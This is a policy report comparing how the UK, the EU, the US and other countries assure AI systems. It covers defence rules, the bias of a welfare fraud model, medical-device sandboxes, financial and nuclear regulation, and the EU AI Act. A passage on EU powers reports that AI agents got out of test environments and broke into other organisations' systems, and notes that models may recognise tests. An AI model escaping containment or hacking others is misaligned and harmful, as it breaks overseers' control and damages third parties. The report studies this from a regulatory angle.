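The Ministry of Defence has the most prescriptive AI rules in government. Its directive, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dates from November 2024 and applies to AI across defence, from office software to weapons. JSPs set out the ministry's internal rules, and the first part of each contains instructions that staff must follow, whereas the Playbook mostly offers advice.

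JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each of the ministry's main organisations must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how the organisation applies the principles. Project teams must assess ethical risks from the planning stage, keep the assessment up to date and refer the most serious risks to senior officials or ministers. The directive also covers engineering, including requirements, data, training, verification and use, and links this work to the ministry's existing rules on safety and security.

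Suppose the army wants software that spots vehicles in drone footage. The team could decide how much evidence to keep under the Playbook's approach, but under JSP 936 it has to show how it set the requirements, where the training images came from, how it verified the model and how soldiers will work with it. A named senior officer is responsible if the team skips a step.

The ministry can impose this because it already runs demanding safety processes for aircraft and ships, and because mistakes can kill people. The same paperwork would be excessive for a tool that sorts grant applications. Other departments could still appoint a named senior officer and adopt the duty to refer serious risks upwards, since both add little work.

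JSP 936 does not set one accuracy threshold for every system, so the quality of the assurance depends on what each project requires. Outsiders can check very little of this assurance. The policy on transparency records gives defence as an example of when to withhold information, so the Ministry of Defence, which has the strictest rules of any department, may also publish the least about how it applies them.

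### The Universal Credit fraud model

People who apply for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot pay their bills before the first payment arrives. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* recounts that in 2020 the NAO found DWP's online system for these advances had been vulnerable to fraud. DWP responded with a machine-learning model trained on past fraudulent claims. The department has used it since around 2022, according to Counsel's *Good decision making*. The model gives each request a risk score, and staff review requests that score above a threshold.

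DWP promised to publish an analysis of bias in its automated systems, but its annual report of July 2024 did not contain one, as the legal charity Public Law Project complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. DWP had already carried out a fairness analysis of the advances model in February 2024. The charity obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, and the Guardian reported on it in December 2024.

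The analysis compared how the model treated different groups when it selected claims for investigation. It found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, and the version of the analysis it released did not show which ages or nationalities fared worse. The department kept the model in use and argued that this was reasonable because a member of staff always makes the final decision.

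Human review is a safeguard, but it does not remove this kind of unfairness. Suppose the model flags 6% of honest claimants in one age group and 3% in another. Even if staff clear them all, honest people in the first group are twice as likely to wait longer for money they need for food or rent. Staff may also be more suspicious of a claim because the model flagged it.

*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, goes further than the evidence allows when it calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias". It estimates that the model profiled around one million people in a year. With so many people, very small differences become statistically significant. If the model flagged about 5% of two groups of 500,000 people each, a gap of only 0.1 percentage points would be larger than chance would usually produce. The disparities could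 be trivial or serious, and only DWP can settle this by publishing their size.

Publication has improved since then, but slowly. When Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* appeared, DWP had one record on the official register, although outsiders had identified between nine and 12 AI tools at the department. In one freedom of information dispute that reached the ICO, DWP cited its duty to produce a transparency record when relying on an exemption for material that a body already intends to publish. A department can therefore use the standard as a reason to delay answering a request.

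The register now includes DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Its public description explains what an advance is and that a machine-learning model assesses the risk of each request before payment. It omits what raises a person's risk score and how many honest people the model flags. DWP has a good reason to keep the scoring factors secret, since fraudsters could use them. But publishing error rates for each group would reveal little about how to cheat and would let outsiders judge whether the model is fair.

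### AI Management Essentials, the tool the government dropped

DSIT also tried to set a basic standard for the companies that sell AI to government. In November 2024 it opened a consultation on a draft self-assessment, *AI Management Essentials tool Self Assessment* (2024), aimed particularly at small firms. The questions covered, among other things, whether a company keeps a record of its AI systems, has an AI policy, manages its data properly and works to reduce bias, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT plans self-assessment tool for AI deployments*. The finished version would have given each section a rating and recommended improvements. DSIT also raised the possibility of building the tool into public procurement.

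DSIT received 65 responses. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* reports that the great majority considered the tool valuable, and that most agreed a procurement requirement would encourage good practice. The respondents also raised three difficulties:

- Small firms might lack the time and expertise to answer, so a requirement could favour large suppliers.
- A company that builds on somebody else's model often cannot see the training data, so it cannot answer questions about where the data came from.
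- Somebody would have to audit the answers, because companies would be assessing themselves.

In February 2026 DSIT announced that it would not publish the tool or require it in procurement. It planned simpler guidance for small firms that use AI. The consultation only partly explains the decision, because many respondents had suggested adapting the tool to different kinds of company, which DSIT could have done.

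Dropping the tool was a modest loss. It assessed how a company manages AI rather than whether its products work, and without an audit, a careless supplier could have given the same answers as a careful one. But dropping it left the government without a common minimum standard for AI suppliers, and DSIT did not propose a replacement.

### Whether public purchasing can raise standards

Governments often hope to improve a market by being a demanding customer. If departments refused to buy AI without good test evidence, suppliers would have to produce it, and many would pay independent assessors for help. Suppliers could then show the same evidence to private customers.

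The law allows this. The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, requires public bodies to choose the "most advantageous" tender, rather than the "most economically advantageous" one, as the old rules put it. The grants department could therefore score a bidder higher for better evidence of accuracy, as long as it said so in advance. It could also use the contract to require the supplier to report results for each group of applicants, give an assessor access and announce every update before installing it.

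Departments show little sign of doing this routinely. Murray told Parliament in 2025 that suppliers must provide enough information for a transparency record, but the official guidance only encourages public bodies to ask for it and to reassure a reluctant supplier. A department that has already signed the contract has little bargaining power. The policy on the standard sensibly advises buyers to raise the matter in the invitation to tender.

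Ward (2026), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament that the government's main route for buying AI services is a purchasing system that suppliers can join at any time. By May 2026 it gave access to 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized. That is good for competition, but the grants department cannot tell from a long list of suppliers which products work. In the same letter to the Public Accounts Committee, DSIT postponed its new framework for buying AI from January to September 2026. Ministers abolished DSIT in July.

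The committee has also doubted whether the wider reforms are real. In June 2026 it complained that officials had marked several of its recommendations on technology suppliers as closed without fully carrying them out, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026).

The government has used its size more readily to get better prices. In 2025 officials told the committee about a deal with Microsoft for discounts across the public sector, which the Cabinet Office called "quite groundbreaking". A planned national programme for buying cloud computing offers a much larger opportunity, as it could coordinate contracts worth £10 billion to £40 billion over ten years, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). Officials now expect to complete the award in April 2027, so there is still time to include conditions on testing and access for any AI services it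 covers.

Like compulsory certification, strict conditions could exclude good small suppliers. The government could avoid this by applying the conditions only to tools that affect people's money, rights or safety, and by paying for some of the tests itself. Many departments buy tools for similar jobs, such as summarising letters or sorting applications. One department could build a good set of test cases, keep it secret from suppliers and use it to test every bidder's product on behalf of other departments. Small firms would then compete on how well their products work, without paying for an audit each time they bid.

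## How sector regulators use assurance

A government department can require evidence in its contracts, but a regulator needs a legal basis to require it. The white paper's five principles do not provide that basis. They bind a company only where a regulator can connect them to a law it already enforces.

### How a principle gains legal force

Software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device, so the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 already require the X-ray vendor to show that its product is safe and performs as intended. The vendor cannot lawfully sell the product without that evidence. The MHRA publishes guidance on how the regulations apply to software, so the vendor knows roughly what evidence to collect. However, the MHRA cannot punish the vendor for ignoring the white paper's safety principle.

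Financial regulators use the same method. The Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, told ministers in April 2026 that their approach to AI builds on existing principles for managing the risks of models, according to RegAlert's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (2026). Those principles apply to any technology, so a bank that has to justify a simple formula for predicting which borrowers will default must also justify a neural network that does the same job.

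| Sector | What the regulator asks for | When | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Proof that a device is safe and does what its maker says it is for | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | The maker may not sell the device |
| Finance | The firm's own records of how it tests, monitors and controls its systems | Mostly when a supervisor asks | Closer supervision, or a penalty if the firm broke a rule |
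| Nuclear power | A safety case covering the plant and the people who run it | Before the operator makes a significant change | The regulator can refuse permission |

The regulators differ most in when they intervene. The nuclear regulator can stop a bad system before anyone relies on it, while a financial supervisor may first learn of one from customers' complaints. But checking every bank's chatbot in advance would take far too many staff, and most chatbot mistakes are easier to correct than a release of radiation.

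Makers of the lowest-risk medical devices, known as Class I, declare their own compliance. An approved body, an independent organisation authorised by the MHRA, assesses riskier devices before sale. The class depends on the purpose the maker states, so makers have a reason to state one that puts the device in a lower class.

### The AI Airlock

The rules for medical devices were written for products that behave predictably and stay the same after sale. In April 2024 the MHRA set up the AI Airlock to find out where AI does not fit those rules. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, where firms try out new products or kinds of evidence under a regulator's supervision. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The MHRA received 51 applications and chose seven products.

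The MHRA helps each firm turn an unclear rule into a question the firm can investigate, and advises on the method. The firm then runs the tests and analyses the results itself. The NHS's *Building on the spirit of exploration* describes virtual tests, which use synthetic data or old patient records without names, and real-world tests, which take place in clinics but do not affect anyone's care. Only three of the seven products went through these tests. For the other four, experts discussed scenarios in a workshop, which can expose a vague rule but cannot measure an error rate.

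The Airlock therefore produces first-party evidence, although a regulator has helped to choose the question. The Airlock is mainly meant to improve the MHRA's guidance, and a firm should not present its participation as approval of its product.

### An AI scribe that adds to the record

TORTUS is software that drafts a doctor's notes from the audio of a consultation. Its maker, TORTUS AI, has certified it as a Class I device on the basis that it only produces documents, which a clinician must check. The Airlock examined whether the software sometimes also influences medical decisions. If that were part of its purpose, it might belong in a higher class.

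TORTUS AI describes its test in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). Software split each note into short statements and looked for support for each one in the transcript. A language model then judged whether any unsupported statement could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. If so, the firm counted the note as having "drifted" from its purpose. One example was a line saying that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos, which nobody had mentioned.

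The firm tried two safeguards. The first, the Shell, checks the draft against the transcript and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The second, the Context Guardrail, filters what the doctor types into the extra-information box, in case the doctor asks the software to do something outside its purpose, such as suggesting a treatment. The table shows the share of notes that drifted.

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
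|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell clearly worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail reduced drift in the simulations, where testers deliberately entered problematic requests, but the firm's statistical analysis found no significant effect in real consultations. Doctors rarely try to manipulate their note-taking software. A vendor that tested this filter only in simulations would have greatly overestimated its benefit in practice.

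The 20% figure is better evidence of how often the scribe makes a potentially important mistake than of which class it belongs in. An invented statement about asbestos is a dangerous error, but it does not turn a scribe into a diagnostic tool. The introduction to the case treats invented content as a safety risk that the maker should control, and says that only deliberate features might change the product's purpose. The judge was also a language model, and the bar was low because it had to flag anything that could "plausibly" affect a decision. To protect patients, the firm ran the real-world test without storing the consultations, so an outside assessor can recheck little of it.

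The clinician's review is supposed to catch the scribe's remaining errors. With the Shell on, about 98.9% of statements in real notes had support in the transcript or in what the doctor had typed. If errors were independent, a note with 20 statements would have about a 20% chance of including at least one without support. Experts at the workshops expected doctors to check less carefully as they came to trust the product, so doctors could miss a higher share of the errors made by a more accurate scribe. MHRA suggests monitoring how long users spend reviewing notes and how much they edit them. These are useful warning signs, but a hospital would learn more by having a second clinician check a sample of finished notes against recordings of the consultations, where patients agree to be recorded.

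### When a wellness app becomes a medical device

The health company Numan brought a different problem to the Airlock, which was to determine what features would make a general wellness app a medical device. Its Nu and Aegis products offer conversation and monitoring to people trying to lose weight. Without such features, a wellness app is not a medical device and falls outside the MHRA's remit.

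Workshop participants first discussed in the abstract what makes a product a medical device, and gave weight to disclaimers and the wording of claims. When they saw concrete versions of a product, they relied much more on what it did. No single feature was decisive. They thought an app that remembers a user's history, uses clinician-reviewed blood results and tailors its advice to a medical condition looked like a medical device, even though each feature seemed low-risk on its own.

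This was a discussion, so it cannot show how often real apps cross the line, but it does show a weakness in any system that depends on stated purposes. A firm that adds one small feature a month might review each one properly and never notice that the product as a whole has changed. Members of the Airlock's expert committee also pointed out that nobody verifies the purpose statement of a Class I device when it enters the market. They suggested publishing these statements, which would at least let a hospital or a competitor notice when a product does more than its maker states.

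### The government's response to the NHS commission

In September 2025 the MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, the commission gathered evidence through several routes, including public polling, surveys, an open call for evidence and the Airlock. It published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

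The main change is from a single assessment towards monitoring throughout a device's working life. The government set out several steps:

- By December 2026, the MHRA will publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices.
- By spring 2027, the government will publish a timetable that says who is responsible for each recommendation.
- During 2027, the MHRA will begin consulting on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them.
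- The government will explore "staged authorisation", which would let the NHS use promising tools earlier, under close supervision, while their makers collect more evidence.

The guidance on changes could make it clearer when an updated device needs a fresh assessment. At present, the maker of an approved device may need one after a significant update, and it is often unclear which updates are significant. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker and the approved body would agree in advance which changes are allowed and what tests each must pass. The X-ray vendor might, for example, get permission to retrain its model on images from new scanners as long as the model still found 90% of cancers in a test set that the approved body kept secret.

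A change of policy cannot remove some limits of monitoring, such as the small number of cases when a disease is rare. One Airlock product, Eye2Gene, helps detect rare genetic eye diseases. If a clinic sees 30 affected patients a year and the tool's detection rate falls from 90% to 80%, the clinic would expect six missed cases instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Makers of such tools will have to pool results from many hospitals, perhaps in several countries, and will still need good evidence before sale.

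Staged authorisation would help patients if the early tools work, but the first patients would bear more of the risk, and hospitals find it hard to stop using a product once staff depend on it. The MHRA should therefore set an end date for each early authorisation, after which the maker has to show its results or withdraw the tool.

### Live testing in finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, also works with firms before it judges them. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms data and computing power for early experiments. Its AI Live Testing is for systems that are ready for real customers. Firms run these systems in the live market while discussing with FCA staff how to test them, what could go wrong and what to monitor.

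Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant to answer customers who have fallen behind on a loan. The bank can check in a laboratory whether the answers are accurate, but it can only find out in live use whether distressed customers understand them, or whether people with poor English give up halfway. The bank could start with 1,000 customers, compare their outcomes with those of similar customers who spoke to staff, and expand only if the customers who used the assistant did no worse.

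Live testing, like the Airlock, attracts firms that are willing to let a regulator watch, so it reveals little about careless firms. Its wider value depends on what the FCA tells firms that don't take part. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawing on both schemes and on its ordinary supervision. Small lenders can use these examples to see what the FCA considers adequate without joining a scheme.

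In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that financial regulators were not doing enough about AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA replied in April (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026), and the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance that summer (Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*, 2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers now expect tougher supervision and enforcement because the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms. Firms would learn more about the minimum standard from a few published penalties than from another set of examples.

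### What financial firms know about the AI they buy

The two regulators published their fourth industry survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 105 of which completed the full version. Of all respondents, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% let them act with broad autonomy.

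Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of the buyers reported a deep understanding of how these systems work, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

A bank that buys a fraud model is legally responsible to its customers, but much of its evidence about the model comes from the supplier. When a supervisor asks how the bank knows the model is fair, the bank may therefore answer with the supplier's marketing material. Even without seeing inside the model, the bank can get better evidence by running its own past cases through it before signing the contract.

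Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had a company-wide policy, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously or reviewing them periodically.

Firms reported these figures themselves. Whittaker (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, notes that the survey was voluntary, and the firms with the worst controls had the least reason to fill it in. The regulators also warn that different firms answered in different years, so part of the rise from 35% to 53% may be due to changes in who took part.

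Some suppliers are too large for any one bank to examine. Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Parliament has given the Treasury the power to designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which lets financial regulators oversee it directly. The rules have been ready since November 2024, but Addleshaw Goddard's 2026 summary lists no designations. Using this power would probably improve assurance more than having every bank send more questionnaires to the same three companies.

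### AI on nuclear sites

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has studied AI since 2020, when the consultancy Adelard reviewed how well ONR's existing safety principles would work for machine learning. In 2023 ONR helped fund a sandbox in which Adelard wrote trial safety cases for AI systems. ONR set out its strategy in April 2024 and published a joint paper with its American and Canadian counterparts that September.

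Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, warns that a nuclear operator cannot rely mainly on testing, because a learned model has no full specification and its reasoning is opaque. Adelard recommends that engineers analyse the whole system, including the people and conventional equipment around the model, before they analyse the model.

Suppose the operator of a vehicle that carries nuclear material around a site must show that the vehicle hits something less than once in a million trips. Showing this by testing the AI driver alone would take about three million trips without a collision. But if the AI makes a serious error once in 1,000 trips, and a simple emergency brake fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, both will fail on about one trip in a million. A few thousand tests of each could support those rates. As with the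 self-driving minibus's camera and radar, the operator needs separate evidence that the two rarely fail together, since heavy rain could blind the sensors of both.

Adelard mostly leaves aside systems that keep learning during operation, because their owner would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases. It also notes that many proposed uses are in design and maintenance, where the output may be easier for people to check. For example, an engineer can inspect a pump that a model has marked as worn, but an operator may have only seconds to check the output of a model that controls a pump.

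This is advice to the regulator, and Adelard still lists research that needs to come first. Progress is slow, but nuclear operators have less to gain from moving quickly than a hospital with a long waiting list, and a nuclear mistake could harm far more people.

### Who owns the risk when an operator buys AI

Most operators of critical national infrastructure also buy their AI. techUK published a paper about this on 30 November 2026. According to Buckley, its main points are that operators should settle who is responsible for AI risk from start to finish, treat the decision to buy as a safety check, and keep monitoring after installation. The paper also asks the government to find out where operators use AI and who is responsible for it, which suggests that nobody fully knows this.

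techUK speaks for technology suppliers, and some of its recommendations suit them well. The paper looks for the owner of the risk inside the operator's organisation. A water company should certainly name someone, because it knows what happens if a pump stops. But that person cannot correct a fault in the supplier's model or learn of a similar fault at another customer unless the supplier passes on the information. techUK does include liability in its wider plan. A fair contract would make the operator responsible for where and how it uses the system, and the supplier responsible for faults in the model, late warnings and updates that it did not announce.

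techUK also wants suppliers to be able to reuse evidence, so that they do not have to answer the same questions for every buyer. This would save buyers money too. It works for facts that are the same everywhere, such as how the supplier protects the model from tampering. It works badly for performance. A leak detector that does well on one company's new plastic pipes may do poorly on another's Victorian iron ones, so each operator should still test it on its own network.

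### Gaps, uneven skills and repeated evidence

Dividing the work among regulators leaves some products with no clear supervisor. Numan's wellness products could influence people's health without being medical devices, and the MHRA asks the wider health system to find ways to ensure accountability for such products. In recruitment, the Information Commissioner's audits covered the use of personal data, but a tool can handle data lawfully and still select poor candidates.

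Regulators' skills also vary. ONR has spent six years building its knowledge with specialist help, and the MHRA can learn from its Airlock, but smaller regulators may have neither specialist help nor a scheme like the Airlock. Even in medicine, approved bodies are still working out how to apply the old rules on significant changes, so two makers with similar updates could get different answers. techUK lists regulators' technical knowledge among the areas needing investment.

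Other companies face too many demands. The X-ray vendor may have to explain the same trial in a different format to an approved body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and each hospital. The Airlock addresses part of this problem by bringing together approved bodies, the NHS, the Information Commissioner's Office and other health bodies on its expert committee.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is the nearest equivalent across sectors. Its members are the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority. In 2024 it began a pilot in which a company could submit a question that concerned several members and receive a joint answer. This helps a firm with a specific problem but does not create a common standard of evidence. In its November paper, techUK was still asking the DRCF and the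 many infrastructure regulators outside it to publish shared expectations for AI assurance. The MHRA and ONR, which have the most experience of demanding safety evidence, are not members of the forum.

### A single duty or separate rules

A single legal duty to assure AI in every sector would cover products that no regulator now covers. It would also suit general-purpose models, since a bank may use the same model to answer customers that a hospital uses to summarise records. Suppliers could prepare one set of evidence, and a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by describing its product as something slightly different.

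The objection to such a duty is that it would have to be vague to fit every case. Adequate testing for a vehicle carrying nuclear material has little in common with adequate testing for a chatbot. Sector regulators know which errors matter, and they already have inspectors and penalties. techUK argues for relying on them in critical infrastructure. The argument about expertise is sound, though suppliers may prefer this approach partly because it requires no new law.

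A common duty to keep records can be combined with sector rules that set thresholds. Anyone supplying AI for decisions about health, money, jobs or essential services would have to record the system's version, purpose, test results by group, known weaknesses and any serious incidents. Any regulator with a legal interest could demand that record. The MHRA would still decide how many cancers X-ray software may miss, and ONR whether a vehicle may carry nuclear material.

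Regulators would need enough staff to check a sample of the records, since a duty to keep them does little good if nobody reads them. The MHRA, the FCA, ONR and the Information Commissioner can each already ask for most of this information under their own laws, so they do not have to wait for an AI bill, which the government has yet to introduce in Parliament. They could start by agreeing on one form for the information.

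## How other countries build assurance

A company that sells AI abroad has to satisfy foreign governments as well as British regulators. Governments differ on who sets the criteria, who does the testing, whether testing is compulsory, who checks the testers, and what happens when a system fails.

| | Who sets the criteria | Who tests | Is testing compulsory? | Who checks the tester | What follows a failure |
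|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Sector regulators, buyers and companies | Companies, private assessors, and AISI for advanced models | Only under sector laws, such as those on medical devices | UKAS or a regulator for some assessors, nobody for most | Depends on the sector |
| EU | The AI Act, with details left to standards | The provider for most listed uses, independent bodies for many products | Yes for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | National authorities | Fines or removal from the market |
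| US (federal) | Mostly companies, with voluntary government guidance | Companies, their auditors and government agencies | No general duty | No general scheme | Depends on existing law and the company's reputation |
| Singapore | A government framework, with targets left to companies | Companies or private testers | No general duty | Mostly the client | The company decides |
| South Korea | The AI Basic Act and the science ministry | Mostly companies | Partly: some duties bind, but certification is optional | The government | An order to correct the fault, then a small fine |
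| China | The state | Providers or assessors they hire | Yes for public chatbots | The internet regulator | The service may not launch |

Britain's assurance industry has grown under a mostly voluntary approach. DSIT reports that, relative to the size of its economy, Britain's assurance market is larger than those of the United States, Germany and France. The size of the market is evidence of demand for these services, but does not show that they make products safer.

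### Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU passed the AI Act, its general law on AI, in 2024. The Act bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, and applies most of its testing duties to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or helps keep one safe, or because it is used for tasks such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. The provider, usually the developer, must show before sale that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

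The European Commission's *Article 43* and a 2026 amendment set out three routes:

- Recruitment, credit scoring and most other listed uses: the provider assesses its own system.
- Biometric systems, such as facial recognition: the provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied the official standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work.
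- Regulated products, such as X-ray software: the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, which now has to cover the AI Act's requirements too.

*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out three steps for self-assessment. The provider of a recruitment tool first checks that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then compares its technical documents with the legal requirements. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the tool match those documents.

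No outsider has to see any of this before the tool goes on sale. The EU is more lenient here than New York City, which requires an independent bias audit every year. But the EU's requirements cover much more than selection rates, and authorities can later demand the documents and fine the provider. DSIT's abandoned questionnaire for AI suppliers had no such enforcement powers behind it. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to more uses if self-assessment works badly. To find out whether it does, authorities will need to inspect a sample of self-assessed tools, including ones that nobody has complained about.

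A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial. This exemption resembles the change plans that the MHRA is considering for medical devices, and both are limited because a provider can specify only the changes it foresees.

The EU also checks the testers more closely than Britain does. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a notified body must apply for codes that describe what it is competent to assess. To assess X-ray software, it would need one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images. By contrast, BSI's British accreditation for certifying AI management lists only the roles a client might have. A hospital could use the EU codes to tell whether an authority had considered a body's competence in medical imaging, but not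 how good the body is.

### Harmonised standards and the new dates

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so a provider faces much the same problem as a British company trying to apply the white paper's principles. The EU addresses this through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

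Suppose a harmonised standard set out how recruitment firms should test for bias. A firm that followed it could show an inspector the results, while a firm that used its own method would have to explain why that method was good enough. The standard would be voluntary, but most firms would probably follow it. An inspector could still rebut the presumption of compliance with evidence that the tool did not comply.

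The standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and a revised one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The international standards also covered management before product performance.

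The delay left providers without an agreed way to comply. It would have been worst for biometric systems, because without harmonised standards, or substitutes written by the Commission, every provider must use a notified body. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
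| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on sale by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A firm that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would need one. The exemption also gives the first firm a reason not to improve its tool. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The EU should have set a final date for other providers too.

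Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real". This is too harsh, because the Omnibus also moved most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct scope and narrowed the definition of a safety component, so some companies will have less to do. It also lets more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, provided they protect the data and delete it afterwards. This makes the legal conditions for testing for unfairness clearer.

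Raposo is right that extra time alone does not solve the underlying problem. If the remaining standards are still unfinished in late 2027, the EU will have to enforce vague requirements or postpone them again.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The EU has moved faster on general-purpose models, giving the Commission powers that AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

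There are no harmonised standards for these models either. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, which helps them show compliance but gives no presumption of conformity.

The Omnibus also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising many products that developers build on their own models. For example, the AI Office generally supervises a chatbot if the same company made the underlying model, but a national authority usually does if a different company built the chatbot. The AI Office can order access to a system, enter a company's premises in the EU and copy its records. A company that refuses to cooperate faces a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses, or up to €5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion.

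The Commission's first known uses of its powers concern accidents during testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could begin that month.

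These cases could show how widely the law applies. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers testing before release. If they are right, the Commission can investigate a model on sale but not a more capable one that escapes from a developer's laboratory.

The Commission can demand access that AISI has to request, but this does not make it a better tester. Evaluators still need the skill to get a model's best performance and to notice when the model recognises a test. The European Union accepts in the Omnibus that the AI Office needs more technical staff.

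### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. NIST's risk framework remains voluntary, and the agency is revising it. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for the federal government. It began as an AI safety institute, as AISI did, and relies on agreements with developers for early access to their models.

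President Trump expanded voluntary testing with an executive order on 2 June 2026. Its aims include working with companies to protect government and private computer systems (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both called the order an important step (Fortune, 2026). Under the scheme that followed, developers can submit a model to the government up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). Thirty days is enough for many automated tests but perhaps not for trials with beginners.

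On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (whose AI business is xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

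The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

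Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors would presumably check. The companies will also write those standards themselves, so two auditors could approve very different levels of safety. Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". That description is fair for now, although an outside auditor with good access could still find serious faults. The accord may be a first step, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Before doing so, the government should set common minimum standards and require each auditor to publish at least a summary. Otherwise the United States could repeat New York's mistake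 of making audits compulsory without ensuring that anyone learns from them.

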